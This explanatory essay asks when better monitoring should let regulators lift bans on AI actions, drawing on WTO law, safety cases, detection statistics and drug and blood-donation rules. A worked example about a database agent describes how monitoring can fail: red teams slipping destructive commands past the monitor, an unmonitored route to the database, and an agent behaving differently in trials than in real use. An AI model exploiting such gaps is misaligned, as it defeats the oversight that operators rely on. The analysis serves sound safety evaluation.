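# When better monitoring should allow AI actions that were previously forbidden

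## Why some actions are forbidden because no one can check them

Regulators and companies control dangerous activities mainly through exclusion and monitoring. An exclusion forbids an action or class of actions, whatever the merits of a particular case. Monitoring allows the action but observes the system or person, so that someone can notice harm, or signs that it is coming, and stop it. When checking improves, an authority may replace an exclusion with monitoring. An early example is the antipsychotic drug clozapine, which left the market after patients died of a blood disorder and returned with compulsory blood tests. AI companies now face similar decisions. They withhold some models, and bar models from some actions, because they cannot yet tell whether the result would be safe. Whoever lifts such a prohibition must decide what a new method of checking has to achieve first, and how much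 evidence to require.

### Three grounds for an exclusion

An authority may forbid an action because it knows the action does harm, as with insulating houses with asbestos. It may also forbid an action because it believes the action is wrong in itself. Codes of medical ethics, for example, forbid experiments on competent adults who have not consented, even if the experiments are perfectly safe. Or it may forbid an action because it has no way to check whether the action is safe. Better checking removes the reason for the ban only in this third case, because a more sensitive test for asbestos fibres does not make them harmless, and better monitoring of an experiment does not replace consent.

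Some actions are forbidden because nobody knows whether they are dangerous, and only research can settle that. Others are known to do serious harm occasionally, but nobody can identify the harmful instances in time. Monitoring mainly helps with the second problem. For example, if a drug poisons one patient in a hundred, monitoring may not make poisoning any less frequent, but it lets a doctor stop the drug once poisoning begins.

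Actions are often forbidden for several reasons, and the reason officials give in public may not be their actual one. One test is to ask what finding would lead the rule's defenders to give it up. If no finding would, their reason was never that the action couldn't be checked, and better monitoring won't persuade them. Better monitoring can also strengthen the case for a rule by showing that the action does harm, in which case the authority keeps the rule and cites the harm as its new justification.

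### The argument for reopening

The case for reopening an exclusion runs as follows.

1. An authority forbids an action because nobody can tell whether it is safe, or because nobody can spot the harmful instances in time to stop them.
2. An exclusion with that ground has a justification only while the inability lasts.
3. A new method of monitoring catches harm at a measured rate, in the setting where people would take the action, and early enough to prevent most of the damage.
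4. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after monitoring and all other safeguards have acted, is no greater than the risk the authority accepts from comparable actions that it permits.
5. Keeping the exclusion has a cost, because people lose whatever good the action would have done.
6. The authority should therefore reopen the exclusion and, unless it finds another ground, permit the action under monitoring.

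Stable rules have value in themselves, and each time a rule is reconsidered, there is pressure to reconsider it again. These are reasons to set a high standard for the amount and kind of evidence required to change a rule, but they hardly justify keeping it forever once the reason for it is gone.

Most disputes will concern the premises about timing and residual risk. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which set out how the European Union should handle risks that science cannot yet settle, the European Commission warned that some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure and can be reduced only at the time of exposure. A monitor that detects such damage in the fifteenth year therefore does not justify lifting a prohibition. The Commission also called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political". Even if better instruments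 measure the remaining risk, an authority must still decide how much of it the public should bear.

If an authority lifts an exclusion too early, identifiable people get hurt, perhaps irreversibly. If it keeps the exclusion too long, people miss out on a treatment or service that would have helped them, and few ever find out. A long ban also prevents anyone from collecting field data on the forbidden action. The European Commission therefore asked decision-makers to compare the short- and long-term consequences of acting and not acting. It gave public health more weight than economic considerations and warned against aiming for zero risk.

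A simple model connects the two errors to the evidentiary threshold. Let q be the probability that the action, even under the proposed monitoring, is too dangerous to permit. Let H be the net harm of permitting it if it is too dangerous, and B the net benefit lost by forbidding it if it is not. Permission then has the lower expected cost when

qH < (1 − q)B, or equivalently q < B/(B + H).

Suppose allowing an action brings benefit B if it is safe and causes harm H if it is not. If H equals B, the authority only needs to be more than 50% sure that the action is safe. If H is 99 times B, it should be more than 99% sure. Staged permission, which widens as evidence comes in from each step, lowers H because a mistake at the first step reaches few people. A reversal condition, a finding named in advance that brings a lifted restriction back, also lowers H because it shortens the time a mistake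 lasts. Both let an authority begin with less certainty than full permission would require, but they do little where one failure could be catastrophic.

### How law makes an exclusion provisional

International trade law describes with unusual precision a ban that its makers must be ready to give up. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, governs the restrictions that countries impose to protect human, animal or plant health. Article 2.2 forbids members to maintain such a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes a qualified exemption for cases in which too little evidence is available.

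The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999) that a provisional measure must meet four requirements to be consistent with Article 5.7. A country may adopt the measure only where relevant scientific information is insufficient, and must base it on the pertinent information that is available. It may keep the measure only if it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of risk and reviews the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

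Japan required exporters to prove, separately for each variety of fruit, that their quarantine treatment worked against pests such as the codling moth. The United States challenged this requirement at the WTO. Japan had collected some information, but none of it addressed the central issue of whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. The WTO Appellate Body held that a country need not obtain any particular result, but the information it seeks must bear on the risk assessment. It also held that the reasonable period for review depends on the circumstances, including how hard the information is to get. In this case the information was relatively easy to get and the duty to review had existed since 1 January 1995, so Japan had not met that duty.

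Four years later, in *Japan – Apples* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body considered when evidence stops being insufficient. Japan restricted American apples for fear of fire blight, a bacterial plant disease, and argued that uncertainty about its transmission persisted despite much research. The Appellate Body distinguished scientific uncertainty from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate quantitative or qualitative assessment of the risk, so a large body of research can still be insufficient if it yields nothing reliable. But some 200 years of studies and practical experience had produced reliable evidence that the risk from apple fruit was negligible, and Japan could not rely on Article 5.7 because of the remaining doubts. In a later dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body accepted that new findings can also make previously sufficient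 evidence insufficient.

The European Commission took a similar view of time limits. It wrote that the provisional character of a precautionary measure depends on the development of scientific knowledge rather than on a date. The measure stays in place while the data are inadequate, imprecise or inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Research has to continue, and in its reading of Article 5.7 the Commission added that neither budgets nor political priorities should excuse excessive delay. The obvious weakness is that, without a date, only the duties to investigate and review can stop an authority that does no research from keeping a provisional ban indefinitely.

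This law mostly concerns learning more about a fixed risk, whereas monitoring changes the risk. Two further provisions partly address this difference. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment, and the panel that first heard *Japan – Apples* faulted Japan's for examining only the restrictions already in force and not others that might work. Article 5.6 forbids a measure if an alternative is reasonably available, achieves the country's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. In the quarantine dispute, the United States proposed testing once for each kind of fruit, instead of once for each variety, as such an alternative. It lost on this point even though it successfully challenged Japan's rule. One scientific adviser to the panel said that extending the existing results to every variety was no more scientific than Japan's contrary assertion. Showing that a prohibition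 lacks support therefore does not show that a lighter check would protect as well.

### Who has to prove what

Under the WTO's SPS Agreement, a country that challenges a restriction must first make a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if the other side offers no effective answer. The defending country must then rebut it. Each side must also prove the facts it asserts. In *Japan – Apples*, Japan argued that exporters' controls might break down and let through immature or damaged fruit. The Appellate Body replied that Japan had to substantiate this claim, and noted that the record contained no evidence of any such shipment from the United States. Under the same rule, someone who defends forbidding an AI action because the monitor might fail in practice would need evidence that it does.

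Who bears the burden of proof under Article 5.7 is less settled. Japan invoked the article only as a fallback, the panel made Japan prove that it qualified, and nobody challenged this on appeal. A later panel, in the *EC–Biotech* dispute over genetically modified products, treated Article 5.7 as a right rather than an exception to Article 2.2, which would require the complaining country to show that the article's conditions were not met. Broude (2007), in *Genetically modified rules*, calls the distinction between rules, exceptions and rights arcane, and attributes most of the trouble it has caused to questions about the burden of proof. The appeal judges have had no recent chance to resolve the issue. They lost their quorum on 11 December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*.

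In the European Union, who has the burden of proof depends on the product. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need prior approval. The law treats them as hazardous until a business shows scientifically that they are not, and until then, the European Commission wrote, the legislator may not authorise use "unless exceptionally for test purposes". For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*. The principle does not itself require shifting the burden to the producer, but authorities may do so case by case when they take a precautionary measure. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, reported in 2015 that most experts do not read the principle as calling for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

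Prior approval seems the better model for lifting an exclusion when new monitoring becomes available. The party that wants the permission usually knows the system best and stands to gain, and the exception for tests lets it gather evidence that it couldn't gather under a complete ban. Prior approval works badly where nobody profits from the answer, as with an old drug whose patent has expired. Article 5.7 covers that gap by requiring the restricting authority itself to look for information, and a sound regime would probably have both prior approval and such a duty.

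### Safety cases

An applicant who bears the burden of proof needs a way to meet it. Several safety-critical industries use the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI, takes its version from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The standard refers to a system that is safe, while Feakins, Habli and Morgan write "acceptably safe" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their wording is more candid, because some risk always remains and somebody has to accept it.

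A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent change records in a live customer database without a person approving each change.

The claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for that database while a monitor reads every command before it runs. The argument linking the evidence to this claim is that serious damage requires a destructive command, the monitor stops most such commands, and staff can undo the effects of the rest from backups within an hour. The evidence consists of trial runs, attempts by hired attackers to get a destructive command past the monitor, and records of successful restorations. The assumptions include that the trial commands resemble those in real use, that the agent behaves the same way in trials and in real use, and that no route to the database bypasses the monitor. If such a route exists, the claim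 could be false even if every test result is accurate.

The claim here is about the agent, the monitor, the backups and the staff together. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also takes a whole-system approach. A safety case made for one setting therefore needs fresh work before it applies to another.

The AI Security Institute expects AI safety cases to combine experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, and facts about the organisation that runs the system. When a red team, a group assigned to break the safeguards, fails to do so, the institute treats the failure as negative evidence, which must be supported by showing that the team was capable and had good reason to try. In 2024 the institute thought it was impossible to write full safety cases for much more advanced models, because they would depend on experiments nobody had yet run. AI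 developers have since published safety cases for particular systems.

### What a run without failures can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case takes the form of a clean record. How much such a record proves is a matter of arithmetic. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

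(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

Drug regulators rely on it. *Real World Safety of Methoxyflurane Analgesia*, to shorten its title, would be a typical case.

That study was designed to test whether the inhaled painkiller harms the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. But about 16 liver events were expected among such patients even if the drug caused none, so the design included a comparison group. When a harm has other causes, even a safe product is unlikely to have a clean record, so it is more useful to check whether the harm becomes more common.

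For the database agent, 3,000 trial runs without a destructive command give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such commands, so a million runs could still include 1,000 of them. The company would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in a million, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million. The true rate may be lower than the bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

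The same guide applies the rule to subgroups, where large totals can mislead. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials touched payment records, the bound for payment records is 5%. Independence matters just as much, because 3,000 slight variations on one command may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate trials.

A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The formula can account for thoroughness. If testers notice only a share d of the failures that occur, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If they notice half, the agent's bound doubles to 1 in 500.

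### What a monitor misses and what it flags by mistake

Once the action is allowed, the safety case depends on the monitor's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most alarms can be false even when both rates look excellent.

If 100 of an AI service's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% will catch 90 of them and miss 10. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Of the 10,089 alarms, just under 0.9% are real. At five minutes per alarm, people would need about 840 hours to review them all, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

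Raising the detection rate hardly changes this. Even at 99% detection, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. The false alarm rate matters far more when harm is rare, as the figures for a constant detection rate of 90% show.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful sessions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

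A monitor's detection rate is an estimate. If a developer tests the monitor on 100 harmful examples and it catches 90, the developer can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is between about 82% and 95%. That range applies only to harm that resembles the examples, and people trying to evade the monitor will look for other kinds.

Suppose nonetheless that the rates hold and that the service blocks every session the monitor flags. An exclusion would stop all 100 harmful sessions and all 999,900 harmless ones. Monitoring lets 10 harmful sessions through and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so the public gains 989,901 harmless sessions, or about 99,000 for each harmful one let through. If the harm is a fraudulent refund, few people would keep the exclusion. If it is practical help with a biological weapon, 99,000 ordinary conversations may not outweigh it, in which case the same monitor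 would not justify lifting the exclusion.

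## Clozapine and natalizumab: withdrawn medicines that returned with compulsory testing

Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection, and natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, occasionally lets a virus destroy part of the brain. Both left the market after patients died, and both later became available to American patients only through a programme of checks that doctors, pharmacies and patients had to join. Blood counts detect clozapine's harm while a doctor can still reverse it, whereas the most useful test for natalizumab estimates a patient's risk before the harm begins.

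### Deaths in Finland

Clozapine reached European markets in the early 1970s as the first antipsychotic that did not cause the stiffness and tremor typical of older drugs. In 1975 Finnish authorities described eight cases of agranulocytosis among around 2,000 patients. Agranulocytosis is an almost complete loss of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and it can make an ordinary infection fatal. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* reports a later, fuller count of ten cases among about 3,000 patients, seven of them fatal. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 cases and eight deaths, but the 17 seem to include patients with milder losses.

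Several countries withdrew clozapine. Estimates from outside Finland had put the risk at 0.027%, less than a tenth of the Finnish rate. American data later showed rates at least as high as Finland's, so doctors elsewhere had probably missed cases.

The case for bringing clozapine back was that regular blood tests could detect agranulocytosis early enough to prevent deaths. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) reports that up to half of the early patients died when doctors diagnosed the condition after an infection had set in. When a blood test revealed it first and the doctor stopped the drug promptly, none died. White-cell counts usually fell over several weeks, and patients usually recovered within 14 to 24 days of stopping, so a weekly test could give enough warning. Doctors had to test every patient because the reaction did not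 depend on dose and no genetic marker reliably predicted it.

### The 1988 trial and the approval of 1989

A drug this dangerous had to offer a benefit that safer drugs could not. Kane and colleagues tested for one in a trial, published in 1988, of 268 patients with treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The patients had already tried at least three antipsychotics, and they entered the main trial only if they failed to improve during six weeks on another. The researchers then randomly assigned them to six weeks of clozapine or chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic, without telling patients or doctors who was taking which. Patients counted as responders if their score on a standard scale of psychiatric symptoms fell by at least 20% and they ended the trial either no more than mildly ill or below a set score. Of the patients on clozapine, 30% responded, compared with 4% of those on chlorpromazine.

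The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved clozapine in 1989. It estimated on the original label that 1.3% of patients would develop agranulocytosis within a year, based on 15 cases among 1,743 American trial patients. The label appears in a briefing for the agency's outside advisers (FDA, 2024). Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. If blood counts had prevented no deaths, these two percentages would imply about one death for every 220 patients in the first year. The FDA acknowledged on the label that nobody yet knew how many patients with agranulocytosis would die despite weekly counts.

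So the FDA lifted the exclusion before anyone had shown on a large scale that the monitoring worked. It had early evidence that prompt detection saved lives, and clozapine offered a large benefit to patients whom other drugs had failed. The FDA also required a system that could enforce the blood counts. Pharmacies dispensed one week's tablets at a time, and only if the patient had a current blood count, a policy known as "no blood, no drug". Doctors had to interrupt treatment if the white-cell count fell below 3,000 per cubic millimetre and end it permanently below 2,000. A national registry run by the manufacturer stopped patients from starting again elsewhere. In nine patients who took clozapine again after a serious loss of white cells, the loss recurred after an average of 14.6 weeks, compared with 24.4 weeks the first time.

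### What the weekly counts achieved

Honigfeld and colleagues analysed the registry's records from February 1990 to December 1994. Of 99,502 patients, 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of its complications. At an incidence of 1%, the low end of earlier estimates, there would have been 995 cases, and the researchers estimated that up to 149 patients would have died.

The estimate of 149 expected deaths is shaky. Honigfeld and colleagues took a fatality rate of about 20% from patients on mianserin, an unrelated antidepressant, but 20% of the 995 expected cases is 199 deaths. Their total implies a rate of 15%, and they do not explain the difference. Novartis, which made clozapine and ran the registry, funded the work and had employed four of the paper's five authors.

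The rate of milder white-cell losses is better evidence that the blood counts worked. About 2.95% of registry patients had a low white-cell count without agranulocytosis, almost the same as the 2.8% in the trials before approval. The drug was apparently as toxic as before, but fewer patients developed a severe loss, as we would expect if doctors stopped treatment in time.

The FDA also compares the share of cases that ended in death, which was 35% for the early cases worldwide and about 3% for the 585 American cases recorded by August 1997. Part of that fall could come from better treatment of infections, and part from regular testing, which finds cases that would otherwise go unnoticed and so lowers the share that die. Counting these extra cases does not affect the rate of deaths per patient treated, which fell from about 1 in 430 in Finland to about 1 in 8,300 in the American registry.

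*The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, in which European specialists argue for fewer tests, cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies covering 448,647 users. It found that agranulocytosis was equally common before and after blood monitoring began in 1990, which is harder to reconcile with the registry's results. If that is right, blood counts did less to prevent agranulocytosis than Honigfeld and colleagues believed, and saved lives mainly by revealing it before an infection took hold. The same analysis found one death per 7,700 users, which is close to the registry's rate.

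### Fewer tests, in steps

The registry also showed that the danger was greatest in the first six months of treatment. In 1997 Novartis submitted data on 96,821 patients. They had 8.6 cases of agranulocytosis per 1,000 person-years in the first six months, 0.7 between six months and two years, and 0.2 after three and a half years. Even the last figure was roughly 30 to 70 times the rate in the general population.

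Novartis compared clozapine with drugs that the FDA already allowed without compulsory counts. It projected a rate of 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years if all testing stopped after six months. Sulfasalazine, an anti-inflammatory drug, had a rate of about 3, and ticlopidine, which prevents blood clots, had a rate of at least 8. The FDA's advisers recommended making the counts optional after a year, but the FDA kept them compulsory and only reduced their frequency.

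| Year | What the FDA required |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Weekly counts throughout treatment and for four weeks afterwards |
| 1998 | Every two weeks after the first six months |
| 2005 | Every four weeks after a first year of normal counts |
| 2015 | Same timetable, with lower thresholds for stopping and permission to restart after a severe loss |
| 2025 | Same timetable as a recommendation, with no check by the pharmacy |

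The 2015 changes partly corrected a problem with false alarms. Between 20% and 50% of people of African descent have benign ethnic neutropenia, a naturally low neutrophil count that seems to do no harm. Its low counts fell below the old thresholds, which kept many African Americans off clozapine or made them stop taking it. The FDA gave patients with the condition separate thresholds. An average false alarm rate across all patients would have hidden the problem, because the errors fell so heavily on one group.

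### The legal test for a compulsory programme

A 2007 law put such programmes on a common footing under the name risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. The FDA may require a REMS if it determines that one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It must consider:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
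- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug should help
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the side effects are, and how common the same events are without the drug
- whether the active ingredient is new

If the drug is already on sale without a REMS, the FDA also needs new safety information before it can impose one.

Compulsory blood tests, patient registries and prescriber certification must meet a stricter standard. The FDA may require them only as an alternative to refusing or withdrawing approval of an effective drug, so it cannot add them merely because more checking would be useful. They must also be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for people who are seriously ill or have difficulty reaching care.

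The manufacturer must assess the programme by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year. It may propose changes at any time if it gives an adequate rationale. The FDA may order changes to keep the drug's benefits above its risks or to reduce the burden on the health system. The test for ending the compulsory measures is still whether they are necessary, so the FDA can remove them while the danger remains. The law sets no minimum detection rate or maximum residual risk.

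### Why the FDA ended compulsory reporting

Clozapine's REMS, approved in 2015, merged six manufacturers' programmes into one but never worked as intended. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the system required a current blood count in its records. Many of these patients may well have had a normal count that nobody had entered. The FDA did not enforce some requirements, and it stopped enforcing the main ones after a troubled change of computer system in November 2021.

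The FDA began a formal re-evaluation in 2023, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025). The agency wanted to know whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether prescribers now understood it, and to what extent they carried out the blood counts.

The risk remained. In an addendum to its briefing, the FDA (2024) reported on 6,488 patients who started clozapine in the US veterans' health system. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia, the current name for agranulocytosis, within a year. The rate was highest in the first three months, but new cases still appeared years later. Based on medical records, one death was definitely linked to the condition and another was possibly linked. The patient whose death was definitely linked had no neutrophils on the 23rd day of treatment and died even though doctors stopped the drug.

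Prescribers' knowledge had improved. In a 2024 survey of prescribers certified under the REMS, 93% of answers about the risk were correct, according to the FDA's (2024) corrections to its briefing. But while the label called for about four blood counts a month in the first six months, two studies of insurance claims found medians of 2.1 and 3.1. About 37% of new users had no recorded count in the month before they started. Even so, the FDA's studies found very few deaths. Its reviewers concluded that the counts remained necessary, but conceded that they did not know how much the REMS did to make doctors carry them out.

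In November 2024 the advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors to report counts and pharmacies to verify them, and 14 to 1 against compulsory training. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), the majority thought the reporting rules obstructed treatment without adding much safety, and pointed to drugs with comparable risks but no such rules. The dissenter on reporting thought a simpler system could be useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

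The FDA told doctors and pharmacies on 24 February 2025 that it no longer expected them to take part in the clozapine REMS, and formally removed the programme on 13 June. This ended the "no blood, no drug" rule, which had forbidden dispensing whenever the paperwork was missing. In its safety notice, the FDA (2025) said that the warnings on the label were now enough and that doctors should keep testing on the same timetable, but it left the monitoring to their judgement.

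The evidence could not show what would happen once nobody checked whether patients were being tested. In any given month, an estimated 65% to 75% of patients still had a dispensing authorisation from the REMS. The veterans' health system kept its own clozapine registry, and about 70% of its patients had roughly weekly tests for most of the first six months. The low number of deaths under those conditions is weak evidence of how safe patients would be at a clinic with no registry and a busy doctor. The FDA's notice also did not specify what finding would lead the agency to bring the programme back, although the law would let it do so in response to new safety information.

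### Did compulsory testing keep patients from treatment?

The main argument for the decision is that keeping the programme harmed patients. In 2023 just under 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other drugs. Psychiatrists' groups told the advisers that the REMS sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment (Psychiatric News, 2025). *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* describes testimony about patients who were hospitalised or attempted suicide after delays. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, objected to the programme's "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024).

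Nobody has a good count of the patients harmed. The FDA first said in its briefing that full enforcement could have delayed or withheld treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. Before the vote, it replaced that figure with a count of 64,208 patients who had obtained clozapine through exceptions to the rules. The new figure suggests how many people strict enforcement might have affected, but not how many lost treatment or came to harm.

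Interruptions matter because clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care to prevent it within two years, against 32% of those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. The Finnish and American death rates suggest that blood counts prevent about two deaths per 1,000 patients, though the figures are not directly comparable because most suicidal crises do not end in death. But a programme that kept even a modest share of high-risk patients off clozapine could have done more harm than it prevented, especially if most doctors would have ordered the counts anyway.

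Defenders of the programme could reply that it was only one of many obstacles. Clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and dangerous constipation. Many psychiatrists have little experience with it, and patients still need the blood tests. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed it, almost 60% agreed that the REMS had delayed treatment, but 68% thought the advantages of the blood-test requirements outweighed the drawbacks. The survey did not include doctors who had never prescribed clozapine because of the rules. Honigfeld and colleagues also wrote that weekly visits might themselves help, since staff could notice a patient who was planning suicide.

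Early data from after the change partly support both sides. Preusch and colleagues followed prescribing among 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions did not jump when the FDA announced its decision, but it then climbed, from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 person-months before the change to 15.0 after it. The share of patients taking clozapine rose only from about 6% to 7%. The higher rate should be interpreted with some caution, because the average number of new users a month fell from 154 to 140 as the number of eligible patients in the database declined. The researchers measured prescriptions but not blood counts or deaths, so the study did not test whether the change was safe.

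### Natalizumab's return under a registry

Natalizumab is an antibody, given by monthly infusion, that treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells out of the brain, where they cause damage. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers, Biogen and Elan, suspended sales in February 2005 after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). PML is a rare and often fatal brain infection in which the JC virus, which many people carry without harm, destroys the insulation around nerve fibres. Investigators soon found a third case by re-examining the death of a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

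Doctors knew of three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) among natalizumab patients, but not how many others they had missed. In *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Yousry and colleagues (2006) examined 3,116 people who had recently taken the drug in trials, 91% of those eligible. They used brain scans, neurological examinations and tests for the virus, and referred 44 suspicious cases to an expert panel. The panel confirmed no new cases but could not rule out PML in one patient. The three known cases gave a risk of 1.0 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8). The patients had received an average of about 18 monthly doses, and the researchers warned that the risk of longer treatment was unknown.

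The FDA let natalizumab return in June 2006. Doctors, infusion centres and patients had to register, and staff had to ask about new neurological symptoms before every infusion. Patients were not to combine natalizumab with other drugs that suppress the immune system, because both of the original cases in multiple sclerosis patients had involved a second drug.

Unlike the blood counts for clozapine, these checks could not catch the problem before it did lasting harm. By the time PML causes symptoms, the virus has already damaged the brain. Stopping the drug early improves a patient's chances but does not restore the lost tissue. The registry was more useful for tracking the risk as patients stayed on the drug longer. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren and colleagues, 2012) reports 212 cases among 99,571 patients by the end of February 2012,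 or 2.1 per 1,000. That was twice the 2006 estimate, though still within that estimate's confidence interval.

### Preventing harm and sorting risk

Bloomgren and colleagues also found that individual patients' risks varied widely around the average. They had blood samples taken before diagnosis from 54 of the patients with PML, and all 54 contained antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of earlier infection. For patients without antibodies, they estimated a risk of 0.09 per 1,000 or less (interval 0 to 0.48). The risk was highest, at 11.1 per 1,000 (interval 8.3 to 14.5), in patients who had antibodies, had taken immunosuppressants in the past, and had been on natalizumab for 25 to 48 months. The more than hundredfold difference therefore reflects all three factors, not the antibody result alone.

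Blood counts protect patients on clozapine because doctors act on the results and the white cells recover. The antibody test for natalizumab identifies patients at higher risk of PML but does not lower that risk. If 10,000 people in the highest-risk group kept taking the drug, about 111 would develop PML, however accurate the test. Testing prevents harm only when people at high risk choose another treatment, stop sooner or accept closer supervision. It can also justify a narrower exclusion that covers only the few people for whom the drug is too dangerous. About 989 of every 1,000 patients in the highest-risk group would not develop PML, so many people give up a drug that would not have harmed them.

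The main questions about a preventive monitor are how much warning it gives and whether the remedy works in that time, while a sorting test depends on how many harmful cases occur in the group it labels safe and whether people stay in their assigned group. The antibody test was positive in all 54 samples from PML patients. This is good evidence but not proof, since by the rule of three up to about 6% of PML cases could still occur in patients who test negative. Patients without antibodies can also catch the virus later, so doctors have to repeat the test for as long as treatment continues.

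## Blood donation by gay and bisexual men

Patients who take clozapine or natalizumab bear the risk themselves and may benefit from the drug, whereas the risk from infected donated blood falls on a stranger. From 1985 to 2015, the FDA managed the risk of HIV partly by barring every man who had had sex with another man since 1977 from donating. It relaxed the rule in 2015 and 2020, and in 2023 replaced it with questions about each donor's recent behaviour.

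### Why the ban covered a whole group

Doctors first identified AIDS among gay men in the early 1980s and soon found that transfusions could spread it. Nobody could test blood for the disease before researchers linked it to a virus in 1984. Asking donors about risk factors was the only protection, according to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), which ended the ban. Blood centres began asking in 1983, but thousands of people still contracted HIV from transfusions and clotting products.

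The first HIV test, which the FDA approved in 1985, detected antibodies. The immune system takes weeks to produce them, so a donor could carry HIV and still test negative. In September 1985 the FDA recommended that blood centres indefinitely refuse any man who had had sex with a man, even once, since 1977, citing the high rate of infection among gay and bisexual men. Blood centres could not identify the donors who had caught HIV too recently for the test to detect, so they turned away the whole group.

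### How testing shortened the window

The window period is the time after infection when a test cannot yet detect it. Nucleic acid tests, which American blood centres introduced in 1999, shortened the window for HIV because they detect the virus's genetic material, which appears before antibodies do. Carter BloodCare, a Texas blood centre, says the window is ten days or less. *Questions on travel and sexual behaviours negatively impact ethnic minority donor recruitment*, a study of British donor rules, reports 132 donors between 1996 and 2019 who had caught HIV within the previous year. Six of them had viral genetic material in their blood but no antibodies, so an antibody test alone would have missed their infections.

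Researchers estimate the risk that remains after testing by multiplying two numbers:

residual risk per donation ≈ rate of new infections among donors × length of the window.

*Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that first-time American donors had 2.82 new HIV infections per 100,000 person-years under the 12-month rule that followed the ban. If there is a ten-day window before a test can detect an infection, it would miss 2.82/100,000 × 10/365, or about 1 infection in 1.3 million donations. In a hypothetical group in which 1% of people catch HIV each year, the same test would miss about 1 in 3,650. Shortening the window lowers the risk from every group by the same proportion, so donations from the hypothetical group would still be hundreds of times riskier. Blood centres therefore still needed a way to keep out people who might have caught HIV in the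 past few days.

### From an indefinite ban to a three-month wait

The FDA and its parent department discussed the rule at public meetings in 1997, 1998, 2000, 2006 and 2010. After the 2010 meeting, a government working group organised four studies. They examined how often blood centres released units they should have held back, whether donors understood the screening questions, which behaviours were associated with infection among accepted donors, and what gay and bisexual men thought of the policy. The results arrived in 2014. The FDA also cited a 2010 study by Seed and colleagues, who found no significant increase in the risk of HIV from transfusions after Australia adopted a 12-month wait. In December 2015 the agency recommended that American blood centres accept men who had not had sex with a man for 12 months.

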